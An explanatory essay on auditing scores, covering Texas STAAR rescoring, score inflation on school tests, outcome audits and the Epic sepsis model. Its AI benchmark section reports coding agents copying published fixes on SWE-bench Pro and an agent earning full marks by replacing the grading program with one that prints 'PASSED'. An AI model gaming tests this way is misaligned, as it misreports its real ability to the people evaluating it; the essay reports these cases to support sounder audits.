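Many organisations let people appeal their scores and use the results of these appeals to judge how accurate the scoring is. The 2026 Texas school tests show why appeals cannot replace audits.

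Since December 2023, Texas has used software to score written answers on its state tests (STAAR). According to the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023), the software first scores every English-language answer. At least 25% of answers then go to human scorers, including unusual answers and those the software scored with low confidence. If a human scores an answer, the human score counts.

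Texas school districts can ask for a human to rescore a test. *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* (Menchaca, 2026) reports that requests on reading exams rose from 2,758 in spring 2024 to 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026. The state raised more than 13,300 scores after the 2026 reviews, equal to about 21% of the requests.

Districts chose which scores to have rechecked and had good reason to choose those most likely to rise, so the 21% figure can't be taken as the share of all scores that were too low. Test results affect whether students have to take extra lessons, whether they graduate, and their schools' A to F ratings. A district also pays $50 for each request that does not raise the score. According to KSAT's *Requests to rescore STAAR tests triple statewide* (2026), the Northside district used internal modelling to pick schools for extra requests, and the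 North East district made none after concluding that they would not improve its scores or ratings.

The results varied as much as the methods of selection:

| District | Tests submitted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas | More than 5,100 | 34% scored higher |
| Schertz-Cibolo-Universal City | 597 | 24% changed score |
| Northside | 60 | 5% reached a higher performance level |
| Somerset | 4 | 75% scored higher |

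The districts did not all report the same measure, and Somerset submitted only four tests. Even within Schertz-Cibolo-Universal City, 29% of scores changed in grades 3 to 8 and only 8% in high school English. Statewide, KSAT reports, fewer than 0.5% of all open-ended answers on the reading exams had their scores changed. That figure is also a poor estimate of the error rate, because most answers were never checked a second time.

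The published rules don't make clear whether rescoring can lower a score. The Texas Assessment Program's *Reporting Events*, a page of the manual for district test coordinators, applies the $50 charge to any request that does not improve the score, but does not explain what happens if the second scorer would give a lower one. ESC Region 13's *STAAR and AI*, a guide from a regional education service centre, lists only two results, an improved score and an unchanged one. The statewide count includes only improved scores.

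This matters because human scorers also disagree by chance. Suppose the original scores are right on average, and a second scorer raises 20% of them, lowers 20% and leaves the rest unchanged. If the state keeps the increases and ignores the decreases, a fifth of the appeals succeed, and the appeals inflate the scores. A success rate of 21% is therefore possible even if the original scoring was fair on average.

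The state also automatically rescored the long written answers of students who were one point below the next performance level. A higher score could move these students up a level, but students who had just reached a level got no such review, which could have moved them back down. Even if the original scores were right on average, this would tend to increase the number of students at the higher levels.

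A separate review also emphasized score increases. Texas Public Radio (2026) reports that about 1.7% of more than 1.6 million exams gained points when experts rescored answers that students had typed as a number, word or phrase. The automated model scores longer answers, so these increases are not evidence about its accuracy.

The appeals also don't show that the software is stricter than people. The software had assigned 58% of the scores that later rose, and humans had assigned the other 42%. If humans had scored exactly 25% of all answers, their scores would have been about 2.2 times as likely to rise as the software's. If they had scored 42%, human and software scores would have been equally likely to rise.

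This doesn't prove that humans were worse scorers either. They were given many of the hardest answers, on which a second person is more likely to disagree. Also, the 25% is a share of answers, while the corrections were to exam scores, and districts may have appealed one kind of score more often than the other.

Rescoring is also limited because it can show whether the software and a human agreed, but not necessarily which of them was right. A judge named Brister made this point in an opinion quoted in the Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests*.

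The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* comes closer to an audit. It reports that all questions met the agency's performance criteria on a full random sample. The software did not perform well on the answers it had marked as low-confidence, which supports the decision to send those to humans. The random sample is better evidence about the software than the appeals are, because nobody picked the answers in the hope of a higher score, but the agency was assessing its own system.

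An independent auditor could draw 300 scores at random and have two trained people mark each piece of work without seeing the original score or each other's. Counting the differences in both directions would show whether the original scores were too high or too low on average. The differences between the two people's marks would show how much of the disagreement was ordinary human variation.

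## Checking scores against a second test that nobody could prepare for

Marking an essay again can show whether it deserved its score, but not whether the student could write another one as good. To find that out, an organisation has to set a different task. Education researchers do this to check whether rising test scores mean that students have learned more. They compare scores on the main test, which has consequences for schools or students, with scores on an *audit test*, a second test of roughly the same subject that has few consequences, so schools have little reason to prepare for it.

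### The part of a gain that does not carry over

Suppose the average score on a state's maths test rises by 0.40 standard deviations over four years, while the same population gains 0.10 on an audit test. A quarter of the gain has carried over to the audit test. The remaining 0.30 may be inflation, but other explanations need to be ruled out first.

Comparing gains instead of levels rules out some alternative explanations. If the audit test is harder, it is harder in both years, so its difficulty doesn't affect the gain. The gain is also unchanged if students try equally less hard in both years because nothing depends on the result. But a change in effort between the two years does affect it. If students tried less hard the second time and lost 0.10, their true gain was 0.20 instead of the measured 0.10, and only 0.20 of the gap is left to explain.

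Differences in content are harder to deal with. Suppose algebra makes up 80% of the main test and geometry 20%, while the audit test gives them equal weight. Teachers move lessons from geometry to algebra, and students gain 0.6 in algebra and lose 0.4 in geometry. The gains on the two tests are then:

- main test: 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.40
- audit test: 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.10

Nobody cheated, and the students did get better at algebra. *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems* (Koretz and Béguin, 2010) calls this shift *reallocation*. Whether reallocation inflates the score depends on what the score is meant to measure. If parents take it as a measure of maths in general, 0.30 of the gain is inflation. If the state wants algebra to count four times as much as geometry, the main test measures the progress correctly and the audit test understates it.

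An organisation must therefore decide what a score should measure before it chooses an audit test. Koretz and Béguin criticise a US panel that skipped this step and concluded that any growth on the national test should be enough to confirm growth on a state test, because the tests differ in format and difficulty. By that rule, a gain of 0.10 on the national test would confirm a gain of 0.40 on the state test. Koretz and Béguin reply that format is usually irrelevant to what people want to know. If students improve only when the questions come in a familiar format, that is a reason to doubt the gain.

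### Kentucky in the 1990s

In the early 1990s Kentucky introduced a new state test, KIRIS, as part of a school reform. In a single year, the share of students who reached the "proficient" level in reading rose from 7% to 12% in grade 4 and from 5% to 14% in grade 12, according to Olson (1994), in *‘Dramatic’ Rise in Ky. Test Scores Linked to Reforms*. If scores followed a bell curve and the standard stayed the same, the average rose by about 0.30 standard deviations in grade 4 and 0.56 in grade 12.

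In RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores* (1998), Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron examined whether such gains were real by comparing them with results on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test that samples of students take in every state. Between 1992 and 1994, 4th-grade reading scores rose sharply on KIRIS but fell slightly on NAEP, according to remarks Koretz made at a meeting, reported in *Testing Expert Sees ‘Illusions of Progress’ Under NCLB* (Cech, 2008). The designers of KIRIS had meant it to measure similar skills to NAEP, so different content is a weaker explanation here than in the algebra example.

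Teachers' accounts also suggest inflation. In a survey reported in *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996), teachers attributed the first gains much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to better knowledge or skills.

Kentucky's reading scores also rose on the national test, NAEP, between 1994 and 1998. Some people suspected that the increase came from schools keeping more students with disabilities out of the sample. A researcher checked this by comparing excluded 4th graders with similar students who had taken the state test. The gain was as large as first reported and statistically significant, according to Hoff (1999), in *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant*. The evidence for inflation is therefore strongest for the first two years, and it does not show that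 the reform failed to improve reading.

### Is pressure on schools the cause?

Koretz blames the stakes attached to test results for inflated scores, while Phelps, in *The Source of Lake Wobegon*, blames poor test security. Phelps re-examines the work of John Jacob Cannell, a doctor who reported in 1987 that elementary students in every US state scored above the national average on commercial tests. With one exception, these tests had no important official consequences for students, teachers or schools. But schools administered them without supervision, so staff could read the questions in advance, allow extra time, reuse the same test for years and even mark the answers themselves.

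Phelps also argues that the evidence against high stakes is thin. He lists a study of one unnamed school district, patterns in scores from a federal programme, and Cannell's reports, which he thinks point the other way. According to a critique in the Nonpartisan Education Review, experiments on test coaching also find only modest effects.

His list does not include the Kentucky comparison. He also disputes the cause of inflation more than its existence, and an audit test cannot settle the cause, because scores on the main test would rise more than scores on the audit test whether teachers had coached students or shown them the questions. Still, Cannell's data are a useful warning that low stakes alone do not make a test trustworthy. Superintendents wanted good results to announce even when the law attached no consequences to them, so someone other than the schools should run the audit test.

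Even NAEP may overstate progress. Education Next's *Revelations from the TIMSS* compares it with two international tests, TIMSS and PISA. US students gained 0.8% of a standard deviation a year on TIMSS between 1995 and 2011, and 0.5% a year on PISA over roughly the same period. Their gains on NAEP were two to three times as large. The article calls about half of the NAEP gains a probable illusion, though the three tests also differ in content.

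### State and national trends from 2009 to 2024

Kentucky is one state, and researchers may have studied it because its gains looked suspicious. *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) makes a much wider comparison, matching two-year changes on state tests with changes on NAEP in grade 4 and 8 maths and reading between 2009 and 2024. It leaves out the pandemic period and any period in which a state changed its test, which gives 628 matched pairs.

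On average, state tests showed 0.05 standard deviations more progress per two years than NAEP did. Since 2015, state tests have shown an average gain of 0.029, while NAEP has shown a fall of 0.018. Two earlier studies of fewer states found a gap of 0.08. Coaching with only a modest effect could produce a gap of this size, as could state tests that follow the local curriculum more closely than NAEP does. The paper does not establish the cause.

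The gap is also too small to detect in a single case. Because NAEP tests only a sample, its two-year change for one state, grade and subject is typically wrong by about 0.047, nearly as much as the average gap. If a state's own test shows 0.05 more progress than NAEP, the difference may come from an unlucky sample. A difference as large as Kentucky's is much harder to explain by sampling error.

State tests still contain real information. After allowing for measurement error, reardon and colleagues estimate a correlation of 0.74 to 0.83 between the two kinds of trend, so states that improve more on their own tests usually improve more on NAEP too. Their estimates for recent years imply this rule for predicting one from the other:

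predicted NAEP change = −0.018 + 0.26 × (state change − 0.029)

For a state that reports a gain of 0.10, the best guess is no change on NAEP. The factor of 0.26 is low partly because state trends contain errors of their own, so it does not mean that 74% of every gain is inflation. These predictions are typically wrong by 0.033, compared with 0.047 for NAEP's own result, and using both tests reduces the error to 0.027. An organisation with a small audit sample can therefore do better by correcting the main score than by discarding it.

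### Audit questions inside the main test

Separate audit tests are often unavailable, and the students who take them may not try hard or may differ from those who take the main test. Koretz and Béguin propose putting the audit questions inside the main test instead, a design they call a *self-monitoring assessment*. The same students answer both kinds of question in one sitting, usually without knowing which is which.

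Some audit questions cover material that the test normally leaves out, and others cover familiar material in an unfamiliar way. One preparation book for a Massachusetts test advised students to memorise right-angled triangles with sides in the ratios 3:4:5 and 5:12:13, because the answers were generally whole numbers. An audit question could instead ask for the longest side of a right-angled triangle with short sides of 2 and 3, which is √13. Students who understand Pythagoras' theorem could answer this as well as the usual questions, but those who know only the two ratios would fail it.

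Suppose students at School A get 80% of the usual questions right and 60% of the audit questions, while students at School B get 70% and 62%. School A's 20-point drop does not prove inflation, because the audit questions may be harder. But School B's scores drop by only 8 points, and the 12-point difference suggests that School A prepared its students more narrowly for the usual test.

The timing of the audit questions involves a trade-off. If test designers include them from the first year, they can measure how hard the questions are before any coaching, but they do not yet know which patterns teachers will exploit. If they wait two years, they can study the preparation books and aim the questions at the patterns schools teach.

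Waiting to add audit questions can make it impossible to measure how much scores have been inflated across the state as a whole, because tests reuse some questions to put results from different years on the same scale. If schools have coached students on these questions, the students appear to have improved more than they have, and the whole scale drifts upwards. New audit questions then look harder than they are. The designers can still compare schools with one another.

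*Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* (2016) reports the first three trials, on maths tests in three grades where earlier research had already found inflation. The audit questions often worked as expected, despite several biases that made inflation harder to detect. The gap between scores on the usual questions and the audit questions was related to school poverty and to having scored just below the "proficient" level the year before, which earlier research had linked to test preparation. But a number of the comparisons showed nothing. The method looks promising, but a small gap is not yet good evidence that scores are sound.

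### AI systems on a second test

AI developers can use a *held-out check* in the same way, as Gozel did by testing programs on cases that the scoring loop could not use. Sometimes it is enough to check that the system being scored is the one people will get. In April 2025 an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranked second on LMArena, a website where people vote between two anonymous models' answers. The version Meta released to the public ranked 32nd. Meta had tuned the experimental version for conversation, so the gap does not measure how much one model's score was inflated, but it shows that the experimental version's rank did not predict the rank of the model users could download.

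Rerunning the same questions under different conditions can also serve as an audit. In Cursor's report *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain describes an experiment on SWE-bench Pro that restricted models' access to the web and to the code's change history. Composer 2.5 lost 20.7 points and Claude Opus 4.8 Max lost 14.1, but the older Opus 4.6 lost less than one. Without the restrictions, Opus 4.8 Max found the published fix on the web in 57% of its attempts and in the change history in 9%.

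Cursor also ran SWE-bench Multilingual, a similar set of tasks, under both conditions. The table shows the percentage of tasks that each model solved.

| Model | Open access | Restricted access | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.2 | 82.0 | 9.1 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2 | 71.6 | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 77.8 | 74.4 | 3.4 |
| Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.3 | 76.1 | 0.3 |

With open access, Opus 4.8 beats Opus 4.6 by 14.8 points. With restricted access, the lead shrinks to 6.0 points, so about 60% of the apparent progress disappears. Composer 2.5 scores higher than Opus 4.6 with open access but lower with restricted access.

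Restricting access may also remove legitimate help, such as online documentation, so copying may not explain the whole drop. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for copied solutions alone. One leading model had copied published fixes on 351 of the tasks it solved. With the code-hosting site GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of them. The other 114 are nearly 16% of the 731 tasks in the set.

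Dan and colleagues also describe another team's revision of the same test. When that team blocked access, 186 of one model's passes became failures, while only 15 failures became passes. Chance differences between runs should produce about as many changes each way, so they can explain only a small part of the 186.

A flawed test can make scores too low as well as too high. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro tasks are broken. Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of the benchmark's tasks, including 141 that a correct solution could fail because the tests required something the instructions never mentioned. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the 642 tasks they kept. Comparing that score with an older model's score on the original set would be misleading, because the new version blocks copying and also removes unfair tasks.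 To measure inflation, developers have to run the same model on the same tasks and change only its access to answers it could copy.

They also have to repeat the check for each new model. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) found cheating in 24% of cases on the original SWE-bench Pro for Claude Opus 4.7 and 73% for the later Fable 5. These rates are rough because there were only 49 cases. Cheating had generally risen across generations but then fell with GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, so subtracting the previous model's inflation from a new model's score could make the estimate worse.

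### Why a held-out check wears out

OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a checked set of coding tasks, in August 2024. Eighteen months later, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) described it as increasingly contaminated, meaning that tasks or answers had got into the models' training data. It recommended SWE-bench Pro, which now also has problems.

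A test can become less useful even if nobody leaks a question, because every published score reveals some information about the answers. Suppose a hidden test has 100 yes-or-no questions, and a developer can submit answers as often as they like. They answer "yes" to everything and score 52. Then they change the first answer to "no". The score rises to 53 if "no" is correct and falls to 51 if it is wrong. By repeating this for each question, they can learn every answer in 101 submissions without seeing the questions.

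Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, simulated an attacker who received only scores from a reused test. In all 20 runs, the gap between the attacker's test result and true performance exceeded the limit the paper had calculated for honest use, and the average gap was about twice that limit. Most developers do not attack a test so deliberately, but keeping whatever change raises the score has a similar effect.

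The number of systems tested matters even without an attack. For N systems that developers built before seeing any scores, a standard formula that Mittal and Gupta use limits how far any test score is likely to be from true accuracy:

√(ln(2N/δ) / (2n))

Here n is the number of questions and δ is the accepted chance that at least one system falls outside the limit. With 500 questions and δ = 0.05, the limit is 6 percentage points for one system and 10 for 1,000 systems. Keeping the limit at 6 points for 1,000 systems would take about 1,440 questions. If developers can adjust their systems after each score, the number of possible systems grows so quickly that the formula may no longer give a useful limit.

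Four ways of releasing less information kept the simulated attack within the limit:

- scoring each submission on a fresh random selection of questions
- publishing a new score only if it clearly beats the previous best
- rounding scores
- releasing the result only once

If the organiser in the earlier example rounds to the nearest 10, scores of 51, 52 and 53 all appear as 50, so a developer who changes one answer learns nothing from the result. Rounding slows developers from learning the test's answers but does not stop them, because a patient developer could still use scores near 55, where one more correct answer can change the rounded result.

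A test with sealed questions also needs secure marking. In the original SWE-bench Pro set-up, the marking software ran on the same virtual machine that the AI agent had just used. Dan and colleagues showed that an agent could get full marks without fixing anything by replacing a program on that machine with one that printed "PASSED". They now copy only the agent's code changes to a clean machine and mark them there.

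Eventually an organisation has to replace the questions. Koretz and Béguin suggest preparing several blocks of audit questions at the start and rotating them, so that teachers cannot use one year's block to predict the next. Some old questions have to stay in use so that results can be compared over time, but these are the questions teachers are most likely to learn to prepare for.

Comparing scores on old and new questions can show how much the scores are inflated. Suppose an AI model scores 85% on questions that have been in use for two years and 70% on new ones. The new questions may be harder. But if a model from before the old questions came out scores 60% on both sets, they are probably about equally hard, and the 15-point difference is probably inflation. For school tests, Koretz and Béguin suggest giving both sets to students in a state that does not use the test. These students have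 little reason to try, though, and in one such high school trial most of them left the difficult written questions blank.

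## How to compare scores with outcomes

A second test can show whether people can repeat a good performance, but not whether they later do well in the job, repay the loan or finish the course. The organisation usually wants the score to predict one of these outcomes. To check whether it does, the organisation has to keep its scores and later compare them with what happened. If it scores people all year round, it can repeat the comparison every quarter.

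### A quarterly outcome audit

A training provider might use software to score its 200 applicants each quarter, admit all of them, and give a fee discount to those who score above a threshold. Applicants would then have a reason to raise their scores, and the provider would eventually learn how all of them did in the training.

When the software produces a score, the provider locks it and stores it with the date, the software version, the threshold and the application. If someone later reran the applications through newer software, the audit would test scores that nobody had acted on.

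Before any results arrive, the provider writes down what counts as success, such as passing an external exam within six months, with dropouts counted as failures. If it waited, it could pick the definition that made the score look most accurate. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports how much results depended on the definition. Among patients flagged by a hospital warning score, 11.4% had sepsis under one standard definition, 6.8% under a second and 5.9% under a third. The standard also has to be absolute, because if the provider counted its best 70 students as successes, it would have 70 successes every quarter, however well the students did.

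Then it waits until everyone has had the full six months. Students who start in late March reach that point in late September, so the audit of the first quarter takes place in October. An audit in July would count slower students as failures.

The provider next compares success rates between score bands. With 200 people, two bands are more practical than five bands of 40, because a success rate of 35% among 40 people has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points.

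The last step is to decide, also in advance, what result will trigger a change. For example, the provider could decide to stop awarding discounts by score if the success rates of the two bands are within 15 points of each other. Without such a rule, managers who like the software can explain away a bad quarter.

Some US public bodies already have such duties. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) reports that federal agencies must measure and monitor how their AI applications perform. A 2025 memo on buying AI also calls for surveillance plans that define measurable outcomes. Bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk in April 2026. In *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the Federal Reserve says it expects the new version to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets. The regulators also withdrew a 1997 guide to examining credit scoring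 models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

### More high scorers, no more successes

Suppose the provider's audits give these results:

| | First quarter | Later quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold | 30 of 50 succeed (60%) | 36 of 90 succeed (40%) |
| Below the threshold | 40 of 150 succeed (27%) | 34 of 110 succeed (31%) |
| Gap | 33 points | 9 points |
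| Everyone | 70 of 200 succeed (35%) | 70 of 200 succeed (35%) |

The number of high scorers has nearly doubled, but the number of successes has not changed. Score inflation would produce this pattern, though there are other possible explanations.

One possible explanation is chance. The gap has shrunk by 24 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4 to 45 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it, but the true fall could be small. The 15-point rule works fairly well despite this much noise. It would trigger by mistake in about 1% of quarters if the true gap were still 33 points, and would trigger in about 81% if the true gap had fallen to 9 points.

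The comparison also doesn't show whether the inflation is uniform. If everyone had gained the same number of points, the 90 high scorers would correspond to the original 50 plus the next 40. Of the original 50, 30 would succeed. If the next 40 did only as well as the average person below the old threshold, about 11 of them would succeed. The success rate above the threshold would then be 45% and the gap 19 points, even though the score ranked people as well as before. Uniform inflation could account for up to 15 of the 24 points.

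The provider can check whether scores have only risen or have also become worse at ranking people by comparing outcomes for the top 50 by rank in each quarter. If about 30 of the later top 50 succeed, as in the earlier quarter, the score still ranks people as well as before, and a higher threshold solves the problem. If only 20 succeed, the ranking has become worse, and raising the threshold won't fully fix it.

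Several other changes could produce similar figures:

- The software may have become more generous. The provider can run the stored first-quarter applications through the current version and see whether more than 50 now pass.
- The applicants may be different. If many now come from another profession, the same score may mean something else for them, so the provider should compare the quarters within each group.
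- The exam may have become harder. Better applicants and a harder exam could together leave the success rate at 35%, in which case some of the rise in scores would be real. Pass rates at other training providers would help to check this.
- Low scorers may be getting more help. Extra tutoring would raise the success rate below the threshold, although here it rose by only four points.

If none of these fits, the provider can check a random sample of the later applications for false or exaggerated claims.

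### When only the accepted have outcomes

Most organisations reject some applicants and never see how those people would have performed. If an employer hires only the top-scoring fifth of applicants, the scores of the people it hires fall within a narrow range. The correlation between score and job performance is therefore weaker among them than it would be among all applicants, an effect called *range restriction*.

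Let r be the correlation among all applicants, and u the standard deviation of scores among those hired divided by the standard deviation among all applicants. If the employer selects only on the score, and performance rises with the score in a straight line with equal scatter throughout, the correlation among those hired is

ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

If scores follow a bell curve and an employer hires only the top fifth of applicants, the standard deviation of scores among hires is 0.47 times that among all applicants (u = 0.47). A true correlation of 0.50 between scores and outcomes then appears as 0.26 among hires, and the employer may conclude that a useful score is nearly worthless.

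Range restriction can also look like a decline. An employer that hires the top half would see a correlation of 0.33. If it then hired only the top fifth, the correlation would fall to 0.26 even though the score had not changed.

The employer can reverse the formula. If R is the correlation among those hired, the estimate for all applicants is

R / √(u² + R²(1 − u²))

This correction turns 0.26 back into 0.50. But it assumes that scores relate to outcomes in the same way for everyone as they do for high scorers, and gaming can make that false. If most high scorers gamed the assessment, the relationship may be much weaker among them than among ordinary applicants. The correction is also wrong if the employer selected partly on something other than the score, such as an interview.

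Small samples add more uncertainty. With 40 outcomes, an observed correlation of 0.26 has a 95% interval from about −0.06 to 0.53. Correcting both ends for range restriction widens this to between −0.12 and 0.80, so the score could be useless or excellent. If the correlation among those hired really is 0.26, the employer needs about 114 outcomes for an 80% chance of distinguishing it from zero. Detecting inflation takes far fewer cases: if 10% of scores are inflated, 29 random audits will probably uncover at least one.

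Rejected applicants have no outcome in the job or on the loan, so no formula can recover one. Lenders often try to infer how the people they rejected would have repaid, a practice called *reject inference*. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, 2024) tested such methods on data from a randomised trial that represented the true population of borrowers. Reject inference was difficult and offered only modest improvements. Allowing for the missing outcomes when evaluating a score was more promising, and raised profit by about 8% when the lender used the evaluation to decide how many applicants to accept.

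The more reliable remedy is to admit a few low scorers at random. Suppose that each quarter an employer hires the top 40 of 200 applicants, plus 10 of the other 160 by lottery. If three of the 10 succeed, the best estimate is that 48 of the 160 would have succeeded. One quarter's lottery gives only a rough estimate, since the 95% interval for the success rate runs from 7% to 65%. If the pattern holds for a year, 12 of 40 succeed and the interval narrows to between 17% and 47%.

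The employer could give people near the threshold a better chance, for example by hiring six of the 40 people just below it and four of the 120 further down. Each of the six then stands for 6.7 people in the calculation and each of the four for 30. Managers shouldn't know who came in by lottery, or they may treat those people differently.

The lottery costs money, particularly in lending. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) calls a fully random sample very costly, because the lender must accept high-risk applicants it would normally reject. A small lottery limits the losses but takes longer to produce a clear result. Where a wrong decision could injure someone, an organisation may not be able to use a lottery.

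### Outcomes that the score helped to produce

A score can appear to predict success because the organisation treats high scorers better. Suppose 35% of the training provider's students would pass without a discount, whatever their score. If the discount let high scorers do less paid work and study more, perhaps 45% of them would pass. The audit would find a gap of 10 percentage points, about as large as the gap in the later quarter. Managers who know the scores can create a similar gap by giving high scorers easier projects or better ratings.

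An audit can also make a score look less accurate than it is. If a hospital's warning leads a doctor to treat a patient in time, the patient may never become ill, and the audit then counts a useful warning as a false alarm.

The simplest protection is to hide the scores from anyone who influences or judges the outcomes. An organisation can also run new software for a few months, recording the scores without acting on them. If it already acts on the scores, it can assign the benefit by lottery. For example, the provider could give discounts to a random half of the students near the threshold and measure how much the discount itself raises the pass rate.

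### Leakage and the Epic sepsis model

*Leakage* occurs when a score draws on signs that someone already knows or suspects the outcome. A lender would have this problem if its default score counted calls from its own debt collectors. The score would look accurate because the collectors had already noticed the missed payments.

The best-known medical case is the Epic Sepsis Model, which Epic, a US hospital records software company, released in 2018. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Hundreds of US hospitals used the model, which repeatedly scored each patient's risk from 0 to 100. Its inputs included whether the patient was receiving antibiotics, which doctors order when they suspect an infection.

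Epic's definition of the outcome had a related weakness. It was based on treatment and care for sepsis, according to the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. In a study published in 2021, University of Michigan researchers used diagnostic criteria instead when they tested the model on their own hospital's patients. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, a review, reports that the model identified 33% of sepsis cases and that 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

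*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) then tested how far ahead of the doctors the model was. The study covered 77,582 stays at the same hospital, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, staff had ordered a related test or treatment before the patient met the formal criteria.

Kamran and colleagues took each patient's highest score up to a cutoff time, then moved the cutoff earlier. The AUROC in the table is the probability that a random patient with sepsis scored higher than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

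| Scores included | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only before the patient met the criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only before the first related order as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, 5% of the flagged patients had sepsis, about the same share as among all patients. So the model did no better than picking patients at random at the stage when a warning could have told doctors something new.

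Leakage may not explain the whole decline. Predictions made early in a stay are harder for any model because less information is available. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that didn't use doctors' orders. Its AUROC also fell between the last two stages, from 0.60 to 0.51, while the Epic model's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. More than half of the Epic model's decline between those stages might therefore have occurred without leakage. Using each patient's highest score may also have lowered the models' AUROCs, because patients without sepsis often had more time to reach a high score.

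Becker's Hospital Review reports that Epic responded by pointing to other organisations that had published positive effects on patients. Such effects are possible even if the model rarely identifies the condition before doctors do. For instance, an alert could speed up treatment that a doctor was already considering.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 visits and stays at four US health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and it beat the first version at every site. When the researchers counted only scores from before the first related order, the AUROC still ranged from 0.80 to 0.90. The second version therefore seems to rely much less on doctors' suspicions.

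The warnings from Epic's sepsis model are still often wrong. At a threshold that caught 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. That threshold ranged from a score of 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a hospital can't safely copy another's setting. The study left out 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site, because those patients became ill in the first hour, before a blood count was available. Epic advises against relying on scores from that period.

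The outcomes in this study may also have depended on the scores. Wong and colleagues identified sepsis partly from orders for antibiotics and cultures, and the hospitals were already using the model's alerts. An alert could prompt a doctor to place those orders, which would make the alert more likely to count as correct. Sepsis rates didn't change significantly after the new version arrived, which suggests this effect was small. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to test both versions with the alerts hidden, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

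In August 2025, Epic reported that more than 100 health care organisations still used the original model, while 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, used the new version.

Freezing the scores would not have exposed the problem with the first version, since its scores were genuine predictions made during each stay. An audit also has to record when people first acted on a suspicion of the outcome, and check how well the scores made before then predicted it.

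### Correcting many scores with a few outcomes

Following up every case can be too expensive, especially when software scores thousands of AI outputs a day. *Prediction-powered inference* combines the scores of all cases with true outcomes for a small random sample. In the form given by *PERRY* (2025), the estimate of an average outcome is

average prediction for all cases + average of (true outcome − prediction) in the checked sample

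Suppose an LLM judge reads 10,000 answers from a customer-service chatbot and predicts the chance that each one solved the customer's problem. Its average prediction is 80%. The company then telephones 100 of these customers, chosen at random. For those 100, the average prediction is 78%, but only 60 say the answer solved their problem. The predictions for this sample are 18 points too high on average, so the corrected estimate for all 10,000 answers is 80 − 18 = 62%.

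The table gives 95% intervals, calculated with assumed standard deviations of 28 points for the judge's predictions and 40 points for its errors.

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's 10,000 predictions alone | 80% | 79.4% to 80.6% |
| The 100 telephone calls alone | 60% | 50% to 70% |
| Both combined | 62% | 54% to 70% |

The first interval is very narrow but almost certainly wrong, because adding predictions from the same judge does not remove its bias. The combined estimate is about as precise as one from 150 telephone calls without the judge.

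*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method, which needs no assumptions about how the software makes its predictions. More accurate predictions give narrower intervals, but bad ones can widen them. If the judge's predictions were just as spread out but unrelated to the outcomes, the margin of error would be 11 points, compared with just under 10 for the telephone calls alone. The company could avoid this by giving the predictions less weight, or none.

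The checked cases must be a random sample of the cases the estimate covers. An employer that has outcomes only for the people it hired can correct the average for those people but not for all applicants.

*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) adds two steps for comparing AI systems. Many judges give marks that aren't predictions of anything, such as 9 out of 10. The first step is to *calibrate* the marks, using the checked sample to turn each one into an expected outcome. If 60% of checked answers with a 9 succeeded, a 9 becomes 0.60. The method fits a curve that never falls as the mark rises, and it can also adjust for length, since judges often favour long answers. To estimate the judge's remaining error, it predicts each checked case from a curve fitted without that case, because a curve fitted to the same cases would make the errors look too small.

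The second step is to test whether the calibration still holds for each new system or period. This takes about 50 to 200 new outcomes. If the average difference between true and predicted outcomes isn't close to zero, the organisation should recalibrate or stop quoting absolute figures.

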